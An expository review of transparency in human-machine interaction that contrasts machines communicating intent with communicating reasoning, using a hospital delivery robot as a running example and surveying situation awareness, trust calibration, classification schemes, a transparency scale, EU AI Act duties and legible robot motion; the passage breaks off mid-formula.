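# Communicating Intent and Communicating Reasoning: Two Approaches to Transparency in Human-Machine Interaction

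## What it means for a machine to reveal its intent or its reasoning

In human-machine interaction, transparency is the degree to which a person can tell what a machine is doing, what it will do next and why. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli et al., 2019) traces the subject to the late 1970s, when researchers began asking how expert systems such as MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infectious diseases, could explain their conclusions in a form people could read. Research on transparency now covers delivery robots, self-driving cars, decision aids and software agents that run on language models.

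A machine can become more transparent in two main ways. It can reveal its intent, which is its goal and the actions it plans to take to reach it, as a car's indicator does when it signals a turn. It can also reveal its reasoning, which consists of the beliefs, constraints, preferences and inferences that led it to choose one action over others. A navigation app reveals some of its reasoning when it shows a closed bridge beside the detour. Words like "belief" imply nothing about a machine's inner life. A robot's belief that a corridor is blocked may be a few squares labelled "impassable" on a stored map.

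Suppose a delivery robot is rolling down a hospital's main corridor and turns into a side corridor at a junction where a nurse is standing. Its designers may have left it silent, or they may have programmed it to play one of two messages, "I am going left to the pharmacy" or "The main corridor is blocked".

If the robot is silent, the nurse has only its movement to go on. When it slows down and swings left, she can get out of its way once the swing is obvious, but she cannot tell whether it is taking a detour or malfunctioning.

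When the robot says "I am going left to the pharmacy," she can step to the right before it turns, and she can expect it to turn again at the pharmacy door. She can also notice if the destination is wrong, for example if she loaded the robot with blood samples for the laboratory. But she has no way to judge whether the side corridor was a sensible route.

"The main corridor is blocked" lets her judge that. If she has just walked down the main corridor and seen that the cleaners have moved their trolley, she knows the robot's map is out of date and can correct it, provided the robot has a screen or button for doing so. If the trolley is still there, the message helps her plan her next trip with a bed. But she can't tell from the message where the robot is going. A robot bound for the kitchen or the lifts could have played the same words, so a nurse who doesn't know the robot's rounds may still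 be standing on the wrong side.

Researchers have no common vocabulary for these differences. Alonso and de la Puente, in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (2018), call transparency a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's phrase for a word with several meanings packed into it. The most common meaning they found is close to the definition above. Some authors they reviewed use the word to mean roughly the opposite of unpredictability, which is closer to intent, and others use it to mean that a robot explains its actions, which is closer to reasoning. Engineers of exoskeletons call a device transparent when the wearer cannot feel it resisting. Wallkötter and colleagues narrowed 263 papers down to 32 on robots and virtual agents and found six different labels in the titles, among them "expressivity" and "communicability". Their own term, explainability, covers an agent's plans as well as its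 justifications, so a paper on "explainable robots" may be only about where a robot is heading.

### Situation awareness

Human-factors research, the study of people operating technical systems, usually describes what the nurse gains from either message as situation awareness. This means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it by these three levels in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts that definition.

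At the level of perception, the nurse notices the robot, its speed and the angle of its wheels. At the level of comprehension, she works out that the robot is making a detour and has not broken down. At the level of projection, she anticipates that in two seconds it will cross the spot where she is standing. A failure at a lower level undermines the levels above it, since a nurse who never noticed the robot cannot project its path. Alonso and de la Puente attribute a large share of situation-awareness problems to failures of perception caused by interfaces that did not present information clearly.

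Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, built the definition of situation awareness into a model of how people make decisions, and named attention and working memory as critical limits on how much of a situation a person can take in. Any message from a machine takes up some of that limited capacity, and a nurse holding a tray in one hand and a ringing phone in the other may absorb only two words of it.

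A fair amount of evidence supports the concept of situation awareness. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, in a variety of domains, where situation awareness predicted performance. That figure alone doesn't show how many studies found no such link, but it explains why designers of transparent machines keep starting from the three levels.

Intent corresponds only loosely to projection, and reasoning to comprehension, because either kind of message can support both. When a robot says "I am going left to the pharmacy," it helps the nurse project its path and understand the turn she is watching. "The main corridor is blocked" helps her understand the turn, but also helps her project that the next robot will probably make it too. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model of 2014, the best-known scheme on Endsley's pattern,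 puts an agent's goals and plans at its first level, reasoning at the second and projections at the third.

The two messages differ more clearly in how long they stay useful. The National Academies committee distinguishes a person's awareness of the current situation, which needs constant updating, from a mental model, the more stable understanding of how a system works. The nurse's knowledge that the robot is going to the pharmacy is out of date once the robot gets there. She also learns from the blocked corridor that the robot keeps track of obstructions and plans around them, and that its record of them can be out of date. This knowledge may stay useful for longer because it is about how the robot works.

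### The observer model and calibrated trust

The most useful message for the robot to play depends on what the nurse already knows, which its software can only estimate. The observer model is the planner's representation of what a person watching the machine believes about its goals, abilities and situation, and it can be wrong. A planner might assume that staff know the robot's daily rounds but not today's obstructions. If that is true of the nurse, a message about the blocked corridor would tell her something new, while one about the pharmacy would not. For a visitor who only needs to get out of the way, the message about the pharmacy would be more useful.

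The National Academies committee thinks AI systems may need models of this kind to do their share of a joint task. Wallkötter and colleagues describe one line of work in which an explanation is meant to bring the person's model of the robot closer to the robot's own. But either the person or the robot can be mistaken. In the hospital case, if the trolley has gone, the nurse has a more accurate picture of the surroundings than the robot does.

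A person's beliefs about a machine also affect their trust in it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See on which much later work builds, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude is distinct from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, for instance because there is no time to switch it on.

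Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the machine is, so that people rely on it when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. More trust is therefore not in itself an improvement, and a message that only makes the nurse like the robot more could do harm.

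Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. The nurse, for example, may trust the robot's steering completely but its map only in the mornings. A stated reason seems well suited to building specific trust because it reveals a particular belief that she can check. An announcement of intent also gives her a prediction to check, but if the prediction fails, she has to guess which part of the robot was at fault.

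That argument is based on design, and people may not behave accordingly. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment by Bauhs and Cooke (1994) in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The way researchers measure trust also makes results harder to interpret. Trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different ideas, but according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. When an experiment reports a gain in "trust", it matters whether the researchers measured it with a questionnaire or by what participants did.

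### Why a goal is also a reason

Messages about intent and messages about reasoning can overlap. If someone asks why the robot turned left, "It is going to the pharmacy" is a good answer, and it also states the robot's intent.

In *Intention*, the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that". Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down on a pump handle. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, he is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping because he is replenishing the house's water supply. In Anscombe's version the water is poisoned, so he is also poisoning the people who live there.

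These are descriptions of a single course of action in a fixed order, and each gives the intention behind the action as the previous one described it. The robot's behaviour can be described in the same way, as angling its wheels to the left, entering the side corridor, going to the pharmacy, and fetching antibiotics for a ward. "Going to the pharmacy" is the reason for entering the side corridor, but it needs a reason itself when somebody asks why the robot is going there. Whether it counts as a "what" or a "why" depends on which description the question is about.

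Anscombe thought such a series ends when an answer says what is desirable about the thing wanted, after which "What for?" no longer makes sense. For a delivery robot, the answers start to describe people's purposes instead of the robot's goals before they reach that point. The ward staff want their patient to recover, and people bought the robot for that purpose. Some papers call this kind of purpose "intent" too. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) puts the purpose for which people created a robot into an "intentional model" and the robot's goals at a given moment into a separate "task model". Only the momentary goals are intent in the sense defined above.

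"The main corridor is blocked" does not belong in the series, because it answers "Why?" without describing anything the robot is doing. Anscombe allowed for such answers, as when a man who kills out of revenge gives a past event as his reason. Her ordering suggests a rough test: an answer to "Why?" reveals only reasoning unless it can also serve as a wider description of the action, in which case it states a goal and reveals intent as well.

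Her account fits machines badly in one respect. She denied that a motive is a cause, but the definition of reasoning above is causal, since it covers whatever led the machine to its choice. The causal definition is more useful for robots because an engineer can test for a cause, for example by deleting the obstruction from the map and seeing whether the route changes.

The psychologist Bertram Malle found a similar overlap in studies of how ordinary people explain behaviour. *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) reports that people sharply separate intentional from unintentional behaviour. They explain unintentional behaviour by citing plain causes, but they explain intentional behaviour in three ways. The most common, at about 80% of explanations, is to give reasons. The standard reasons are a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. For example, a student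 who chose to major in psychology said that she wanted to go to graduate school in counselling and thought psychology was the right background for it. The two rarer ways are to cite the history behind someone's reasons ("she is friendly", to explain a dinner invitation) and to cite the factors that made success possible ("she had practised all week").

Malle also distinguishes desires from intentions, which engineers tend to conflate. An intention is always to perform an action oneself, results from some reasoning, and carries a commitment to act. A desire can be for anything and is usually an input to that reasoning. The two combine in the formula "I intend to A because I want O", where A is an action and O is an outcome. For example, "I am going left to the pharmacy" states both an intention (going left) and a desired outcome (reaching the pharmacy), which is a reason for going left. Engineers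 use "intent" for both, so no definition of the term can exclude reasons entirely.

Listeners make intent and reasoning even harder to separate, because they infer what they aren't told. Malle observes that people can mention a single reason and trust their audience to supply the rest. A porter who hears that the main corridor is blocked, and who knows that this robot serves only the pharmacy, will work out the robot's goal and its next two turns. The inference depends on assuming that the robot is rational, meaning that its actions make sense given its goals and beliefs. People seem to assume this of machines. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) gives the example of someone remarking that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of treating a system the "intentional stance". According to *Explanation in Artificial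 Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), de Graaf and Malle argue that people will also expect machines to explain themselves in the terms used to explain human behaviour.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that people accept goals as explanations. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), Gyevnar and colleagues collected more than 1,300 explanations of what a car did in 14 driving scenarios. Participants rated purpose-based explanations significantly higher than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened under other conditions. It made no difference whether they believed a person or a computer was driving. These ratings measure perceived quality, and people can rate an explanation highly without being able to use it for anything else. They do show that when a car announces its goal, many passengers will consider its behavior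 explained.

### Sorting messages by the question they answer

The wording of a message does not by itself show whether it communicates intent or reasoning, so the practical rule is to classify the message by the question it answers for the recipient. A message communicates intent if it answers "What is the machine trying to do?" or "What will it do next?", and reasoning if it answers "Why did it do that?" Goals can answer either kind of question, so they should be marked as a shared case wherever they appear.

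| Message from the robot | Question it answers for the nurse | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "I am turning left." | What will it do next? | Intent |
| "I am going to the pharmacy." | What is it trying to do? Why did it turn? | Shared case |
| "The main corridor is blocked." | Why this route? | Reasoning (a belief) |
| "I keep out of the main corridor during visiting hours." | Why this route? | Reasoning (a constraint) |
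| "My left wheel slipped." | What made it swerve? | Neither: a cause of unintended movement |

Messages that reveal both intent and reasoning are common in the literature. Lyons imagines a search-and-rescue drone that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the operator knows the drone is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault if the operator believes it is returning to base. Lyons presents announcing the drone's current phase as a way both to communicate intent and to show why the drone behaves as it does.

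Goals are often weak reasons, however, because they don't explain why the machine chose one action over another. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle merges in front of it. The car could have slowed down smoothly, or kept its speed and relied on the other driver to yield. "I am avoiding a collision" explains why the car responded but not why it braked hard, since the gentler options may also have prevented a collision. Similarly, if both corridors lead to the pharmacy, someone who asks why the hospital robot goes left rather than straight on needs to hear about the blockage, not just the destination.

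Messages about intent and messages about reasoning also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe noted that a statement of intention can be false because the person is lying or because they don't carry the intention out. Similarly, a hospital robot might announce "left to the pharmacy" when its planner has no such plan, or it might have that plan and then change it when a bed rolls into the way. In both cases, a nurse will find out by watching the robot.

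Suppose a robot tells a nurse that it turned into a side corridor because the main one was blocked. If the main corridor is clear, the robot's belief is false, but it still explains the turn. Malle calls this feature of reasons subjectivity. For example, "she thought she was late for her class" explains why a student rushed off even if she had plenty of time. The harder case is when the main corridor is blocked, but the blockage played no part in the choice because the robot takes the side corridor every afternoon anyway. The robot's statement about the corridor is then true but doesn't explain the turn. An explanation is faithful only if it names the factors that caused the choice, and the nurse cannot check that by looking at the corridor.

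### Content, timing and channel

Intent and reasoning are kinds of content that a message can carry. A message also has a timing (before, during or after the action) and a channel, such as movement, light, speech or text. A designer can in principle choose content, timing and channel independently, but in practice the same combinations tend to recur.

Some definitions tie what a system reveals to when it reveals it. The National Academies committee divides transparency into "display transparency", a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, and "explainability", which provides information on its logic or reasoning "in a backward-looking manner". The committee believes that operators under time pressure will decide mainly from the real-time display, while explanations improve their mental models for the next occasion. This seems sensible for the busy military settings it has in mind.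 But the committee also allows that a system can explain a decision after making it and before acting on it. A hospital robot, for example, may decide on a detour twenty metres before a junction because its map shows the main corridor as blocked. If its speaker plays "The main corridor is blocked" at that point, a nurse who knows otherwise can object in time to save the robot a trip. If the message plays after the turn, she can only report that the map is out of date. An announcement of the turn itself loses its value even faster, because people need to hear it before the robot passes if they are to step aside.

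The best time to give operators information about a system remains in dispute. The committee reports one view that learning systems increase the need for real-time transparency, because their behaviour drifts from what operators learned in training. On the opposing view, operators in demanding environments have no attention to spare, so they must get the information in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. The committee also does not settle whether information should come continuously, in sequence or on request.

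Channels differ in what they can convey. A robot can show that it is about to turn left by drifting left early or by using a strip of lights. Researchers call motion legible when it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. There is no obvious way for motion or lights to convey the reason for the turn, such as a trolley standing in a corridor out of sight. Speech and text can convey both intent and reasoning, but speech adds noise to a ward at night, and a nurse has to stop to read text on a screen.

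Intent and reasoning are hard to compare when the messages that convey them also differ in timing and medium. Suppose a hospital robot shows one group of nurses an arrow of light before each turn and gives another group a spoken explanation afterward, and the arrow group has fewer near-collisions. The arrow may have worked better because it showed intent, because it came earlier, or because a glance takes less effort than listening. To isolate the effect of content, an experimenter would have to present both messages as spoken sentences of about the same length, in the same voice and at the same distance from the junction. Even then, a statement of intent such as "I am going left to the pharmacy" would give some nurses a reason, and an explanation such as "The main corridor is blocked" would give those who know the building a fair idea of where the robot was going.

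## How reviews, models and rules sort transparency

Between 2013 and 2025, researchers published at least seven schemes for sorting what machines disclose to people. None uses intent and reasoning as its only two classes. Most can accommodate both, but they separate them differently, so the same message can count as intent in one scheme and reasoning in another.

### Where goals, beliefs and reasons end up

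In the scheme Lyons proposed in 2013, the hospital robot's message "The main corridor is blocked" belongs to an "environment model", which covers what a robot knows about terrain, weather, hostile forces and time limits. A separate "analytical model" covers how the robot weighs such facts. Lyons gives the example of a robot that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this and learns that the ground sensors are compromised can take over more of the navigation.

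The analytical model describes how a robot makes decisions in general, and Lyons thinks people can learn it in training. A robot's reason for making a particular turn is split across three models. The blockage goes in the environment model, the rule that makes a detour preferable to waiting goes in the analytical model, and the robot's current goal goes in the task model. The intentional model holds the robot's purpose and its general rules of conduct, such as when it might override a human order.

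Wallkötter and colleagues come closer to a two-way split. They write that an agent should be able to explain its reasoning ("justification"), its view of the environment ("internal state") and its plans ("intent"). If the beliefs behind a choice count as reasoning, the first two merge, leaving reasoning and intent. But they name these three abilities only in the introduction to their review. They sort its 32 papers by the term in the title, the social cue (speech, text, movement or imagery) and the outcome the researchers measured, so the review's tables can't show how many of the papers explain a robot's reasons.

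The word "intent" stretches furthest in a review of 77 papers by Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*. They extracted 172 separate things that robots communicated, called all of them intents, and sorted them into four types:

- Motion intents (93 of the 172) announce what the robot will do, such as the path it will take or the object it will pick up.
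- State intents (39) report the robot's own condition, or what it has perceived around it.
- Instruction intents (27) ask a person for help, for example to open a door.
- Attention intents (13) make a person look at the robot or at some object. One robot did this for deaf users by gently bumping into them.

Only the motion intents clearly communicate a goal or a planned action. Twelve of the state intents report how the robot perceives the world, as when a projector outlines the objects that a robot has detected on a table. These reports show the robot's beliefs, so a person who sees that the robot has missed a cup learns something about its reasoning. The remaining state intents, along with the instructions and calls for attention, don't fit well as either intent or reasoning. The review thus includes ways of showing beliefs under the heading of intent, but it has no type for the reason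 a robot chose one path over another.

*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* separates transparency as observable, predictable behaviour from transparency as explainability. These categories differ mostly in the channel of communication, since Alonso and de la Puente treat an explanation as something in natural language. They therefore don't match the distinction between intent and reasoning. Observable behaviour, as the review defines it, includes understanding why the system acts, and the category includes a definition of transparency as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision-making. Explainability includes software that describes a robot's route in sentences, which often communicates intent.

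Their section on explainability also borrows a list of questions from DARPA, the US military's research agency. An explanation interface should let users find out why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct an error. The first question is about the reasoning behind a choice, while the rest are about the machine's abilities and how to manage it.

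Schött, Amin and Butz (2023), in *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction*, use more classes. They coded 71 papers by what was meant to be made transparent: the robot's behaviour, intentions or purpose, decision-making, tasks, capabilities, beliefs, or the cause of a failure. A paper could have several codes. This is the most useful of the seven schemes for separating intent from reasoning, because readers who prefer another division can regroup the codes.

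### Levels of transparency

Two of the schemes rank what a machine discloses. Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the SAT model in 2014, in a technical report for the US Army Research Laboratory. They treat transparency as a quality of an interface, namely how well it lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. As Alonso and de la Puente summarise it, the model has three levels:

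- Level 1 supports perception of the agent's current state, goals, planning and progress.
- Level 2 supports comprehension of the reasoning behind its behaviour, and of its limitations.
- Level 3 supports projection, with predictions and probabilities of success or failure based on past performance.

The SAT model has been influential. Wallkötter and colleagues say that the dominant strand in their review, research on robots and agents that support human decisions, usually defines explainability by the SAT levels.

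In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) also base three levels on Endsley's account of situation awareness, but they define them differently. Level 1 contains sensor readings and operating status, Level 2 contains goals, constraints and decision logic, and Level 3 contains planned actions and predicted outcomes. They call the whole scheme a design space for "intent communication", which makes reasoning one level of intent.

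The two schemes differ because Endsley's levels describe a person's awareness, and a machine's plan can support more than one level. An operator can perceive the plan as part of the agent's current state, as in the SAT model, or use it to project what comes next, as Li and colleagues propose. The table shows where each of the seven schemes puts four pieces of information about the hospital robot.

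| Scheme | Its goal (the pharmacy) | Its next action (turning left) | Its view of its surroundings (a blocked corridor) | How it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons | Task model | Task model | Environment model | Analytical model |
| SAT model | Level 1 | Level 1 | Not listed separately | Level 2 |
| Alonso and de la Puente | Observable, predictable behaviour | Observable, predictable behaviour | Observable, predictable behaviour | Either category |
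| Wallkötter and colleagues | Not listed separately | Intent | Internal state | Justification |
| Pascher and colleagues | No type | Motion intent | State intent | No type |
| Schött and colleagues | Intentions or tasks | Intentions or behaviour | Beliefs | Decision-making |
| Li and colleagues | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 2, as a constraint | Level 2 |

This makes it hard to interpret any claim that "higher transparency" helps people. Suppose each display level includes everything from the level below it, and nurses in an experiment make fewer mistakes with a Level 2 display than with a Level 1 display. If the experiment used the SAT levels, both displays showed that the robot was going left to the pharmacy, and only the Level 2 display showed that the main corridor was blocked. The improvement would then be evidence that showing the robot's reasoning helps.

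If the study used Li and colleagues' levels, the Level 1 display showed little more than speed and sensor status. The Level 2 display added both the destination and the blockage, so the improvement could have come from either. A gain between Level 2 and Level 3 is also ambiguous. In the SAT model it would come from forecasts, such as a 90% chance of reaching the pharmacy before it closes, but in the newer scheme it might come from learning that the robot is about to turn left, which plainly states its intent.

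Higher levels also add information, so a display at Level 3 takes longer to read. If a study finds no benefit, the projections may be useless, or participants may not have had time to read them. The levels also don't rank messages by how much they help. A visitor who only has to step out of the robot's way needs Level 1 of the SAT model or Level 3 of the other scheme, but doesn't need Level 2 of either. A result about "higher transparency" is therefore informative only if the researchers say which items they added to the display.

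The numbering can also mislead designers. Li and colleagues advise delivering Level 1 messages in real time and holding Level 3 messages until the person has a quiet moment. This suits a forecast of the afternoon's deliveries, but Level 3 also includes planned actions, so a designer who followed the advice literally would delay announcing a turn until after the robot had made it. The scheme's second dimension, which separates immediate actions from short-term plans and long-term goals, partly solves this because the turn would count as an immediate action and a designer could time the announcement accordingly. The advice would be safer if it based timing on that dimension instead of the level.

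Li and colleagues' worked examples also show that the same content can easily fit more than one level. In one, a collaborative robot makes a worker's wearable device vibrate when the robot is ready to start drilling with the worker. They put this at Level 2 because it conveys the robot's understanding of the joint task, but to the worker it mainly means that the robot is about to move. In another, a car projects two routes to the airport onto the road, with the time and cost of each. They put this at Level 3 because it shows a future plan, although the times and costs are the car's reasons for preferring the motorway.

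### How much research there is on each side

The counts by Schött and colleagues show roughly how researchers have divided their attention. The right-hand column below regroups their categories by the distinction between communicating intent and communicating reasoning.

| What the paper makes transparent | Papers | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Robot behaviour | 32 | Could be either |
| Intentions or purpose | 17 | Intent |
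| Decision-making | 16 | Reasoning |
| Tasks | 13 | Intent |
| Capabilities | 12 | Neither |
| Beliefs, for example about the environment | 8 | Reasoning |
| Cause of failure | 6 | Reasoning, with exceptions |

Some papers appear in more than one row, so adding up the row totals would count them twice. Three rows also list more papers than their stated totals. Counting each listed paper once gives 18 papers on the intent side only, 19 on the reasoning side only and 12 on both. Another 15 appear only under behaviour or capabilities, and seven appear nowhere in the table.

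So neither intent nor reasoning has been neglected. The bigger obstacle to sorting the papers this way is that almost a third can't be assigned to either. "Robot behaviour", the largest category, is the hardest to classify because a paper can explain behaviour by saying what the robot is doing or why. Capabilities are hard to classify for a different reason. "I can't lift more than five kilos" describes the robot regardless of what it is doing, but becomes a reason when the robot refuses a heavy box.

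Two of the categories that the table assigns to a side fit less neatly than it suggests. "Intentions or purpose" combines a robot's momentary goals with what people built it for, which Lyons took care to separate. A "cause of failure" may be part of the robot's reasoning, such as a false belief, or something outside it, such as a slipping wheel.

The 12 papers that cover both kinds of content do not necessarily compare them directly. One of the 12, Lyons's own paper, proposes models and reports no experiment. Of all 71 papers, 20 are surveys or design concepts without a user study.

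Schött and colleagues checked whether researchers favour particular channels for particular content. They found no correlation they thought worth reporting, with coefficients between −0.32 and 0.33. This is surprising if motion and lights convey reasons as poorly as they seem to. In their classification of methods, they note that movement, gaze and facial expressions do not offer in-depth explanations. Their categories may be too coarse to show a preference, since text and speech are the most common channels and can carry any content.

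Results are also hard to compare across the literature because studies differ in their tasks and aims, as the way Wallkötter and colleagues group their papers shows. In the decision-support strand, people judge a machine's recommendation, and a key question is how much they trust it depending on how detailed its justification is. In a separate strand, people watch a robot, a video or a map of its plan, and the researchers want them to understand the robot's internal state or intent. Those studies typically aim for robustness, meaning fewer failures in the interaction.

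Studies of reasoning and studies of intent therefore tend to differ in what participants do and in what researchers measure, as well as in content. The review lists nine papers in which explainability raised trust and one that found no significant difference. Ten papers found that it improved robustness and one found no significant difference. For efficiency, usually the time a task takes, three found an improvement and four found no significant difference. The review reports no significant negative effects. These tallies suggest that disclosing something is often better than disclosing nothing, but because the studies differ in these ways, the tallies can't show which kind of disclosure produced the benefit.

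### A questionnaire for transparency

Most robotics researchers who claim to have made a robot easier to understand haven't tested this carefully. Schött and colleagues found that only 24 of the 71 papers in their survey measured understanding, mainly by asking participants to rate statements such as "I understand the robot's decision making process". Testing matters because a robot's explanations can reduce understanding, as they did in a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds that the survey cites.

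A few researchers had written questions that separate the two kinds of content. In a study of robots that fail at a task, Kwon and colleagues asked participants whether they had understood the robot's goal but not the cause of its failure. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) later built the first validated general scale, with 1,223 participants, in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*.

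They started with four supposed dimensions of transparency. Legibility meant whether a person can tell what a robot is doing, explainability why it is doing it, and predictability what it will do next. "Meta-understanding" meant whether a person can form a mental model of how the robot works. (Research on robot motion defines legibility and predictability more narrowly.) They wrote 64 statements, 16 for each dimension, for people to rate from 1 to 7.

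In the first experiment, 322 people looked at pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. The scene had eight versions, in which the robot's explainability, legibility and predictability were each either low or high. The researchers used factor analysis, a method that groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together. They dropped statements that fitted no group, fitted several, or nearly duplicated another. This left 26 statements in three groups, which they named Illegibility, Explainability and Predictability, with no separate group for meta-understanding.

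A second experiment tested the three-group structure on 901 people who watched videos of the humanoid robot Pepper. About 300 people used each of the English, German and Italian versions. The structure fitted the English and Italian answers well and the German ones less well. It also fitted better than the alternatives, which included a single transparency score and the original four dimensions. Average scores are harder to compare across languages, because people seem to have answered some statements differently depending on the version.

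The three groups of statements only partly separate intent from reasoning. The nine Predictability statements fit intent fairly well because they are about the robot's next moves, for example "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions". The seven Explainability statements are about reasons, but most are about whether the robot gives clear or useful explanations. A person could agree with all of them and still be wrong about why the robot acted. The ten Illegibility statements mix intent and reasoning, with "I am confused about the robot's general objectives" alongside "I cannot explain the robot's behavior".

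The scores also tend to rise and fall together. Correlations between the three groups ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across the two experiments, where 1 would mean they always moved in step. The first experiment varied the three properties separately, so their effects can be examined more closely. The figures below are partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in a score that a change accounts for once the other effects are set aside.

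| What the pictures varied | Effect on Illegibility score | Effect on Explainability score | Effect on Predictability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Legibility | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Predictability | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Varying explainability had the largest effect on every score. It even changed how predictable the robot seemed (0.12) more than varying predictability did (0.07). People who hear a reason may feel able to anticipate what comes next, which would fit the way listeners infer goals from reasons. But the explanations may also have been the most noticeable change in the pictures, which could account for their larger effect. The experiment measured only impressions and didn't ask anyone to predict where the robot would go, so it can't show whether explanations improved people's predictions.

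Researchers who compare intent with reasoning can use the scale, but they should report the Explainability and Predictability scores separately, because an overall score would hide the difference they are looking for. They should also add a test of what participants know.

The scale's publication history includes a small dispute over whether intent belongs under transparency. The 2024 preprint of *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* opens with a person in a kitchen who wants ice cream and lets a friend know by saying so or pointing at the freezer. A reviewer for the journal objected that the example seemed to mistake intention (the "what") for transparency, and in particular for explainability (the "why" and "how"). Angelopoulos and colleagues removed the example.

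### What standards and laws require

Official definitions of transparency are closer to that reviewer's view. The ethics initiative of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, defines transparency as the property that makes it possible to discover "how and why the system made a particular decision", or why a robot acted as it did. The definition concerns the reasoning behind past decisions and actions. Alonso and de la Puente reviewed the initiative when its transparency standard, now IEEE 7001, was still the draft P7001. They report that the standard sets out levels of transparency for users, certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers and the general public.

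Sorting transparency by stakeholder avoids one weakness of the SAT model and its relatives, which assume that everyone should move through the same sequence of levels. If the hospital robot knocks over a patient, an investigator will want to know what its sensors registered and why its planner chose that path. Winfield and Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box" for such cases, a recorder like those in aircraft. The patient, a member of the public, could have been helped by a warning that the robot was about to turn. A definition of transparency based on how and why the system made its decision does not obviously cover that warning.

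The European Union's AI Act is more specific about who must disclose what to whom. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite its Article 13 to show that transparency is now a legal condition for deploying AI and robots, but Article 13 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. This information resembles what Lyons put in the intentional and analytical models, but deployers receive it in a document before they use the system, and Article 13 does not require a machine to signal its next move.

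Article 86 applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects an individual. If that person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is a right to have the reasoning explained after the decision, by the organisation rather than the machine.

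Article 13 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

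It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 is also postponed until December 2027. The article depends on the same list of high-risk uses, but it is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Organisations that make such decisions with AI therefore can't safely assume a delay.

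## Showing intent through movement

These schemes and laws mostly cover information that people get from a display, a document or a spoken message. A robot can also show its intent by how it moves, as when the hospital robot drifts left before it turns.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, put this idea into mathematical form. They called motion legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. They argued that these properties are different and often conflict, whereas roboticists had often assumed that people will understand a robot if it moves as they expect.

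*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses handwriting to explain the difference between legible and predictable motion. People write carefully when someone else has to read their writing, but scrawl out of habit in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl, even though it is harder to read.

Legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the action. For example, someone who sees a person pouring coffee beans into a grinder infers that the person wants coffee. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal, as when someone who knows that the person wants coffee expects them to pour the beans into the grinder.

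### How an observer infers a goal from a path

In the model, the observer expects the robot to reach its goals efficiently. A cost function, C, measures what the observer counts as inefficient, such as the length of the path. The observer expects the path with the lowest cost but would not be very surprised by one with a slightly higher cost, so a path's probability is proportional to exp(−C), which falls exponentially as the cost rises.

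Suppose the robot has moved from its starting point S to its current position Q, and G is one of the places it might be going. To judge how well the movement fits G, the model compares the paths from S to G that begin in this way with all possible paths from S to G. Adding up every path is difficult, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each total using only the cheapest path in it. Bayes' rule then combines the result with P(G), the probability the observer gave to G before the robot moved:

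P(G, given the path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to G)) ÷ exp(−cheapest cost from S to G)

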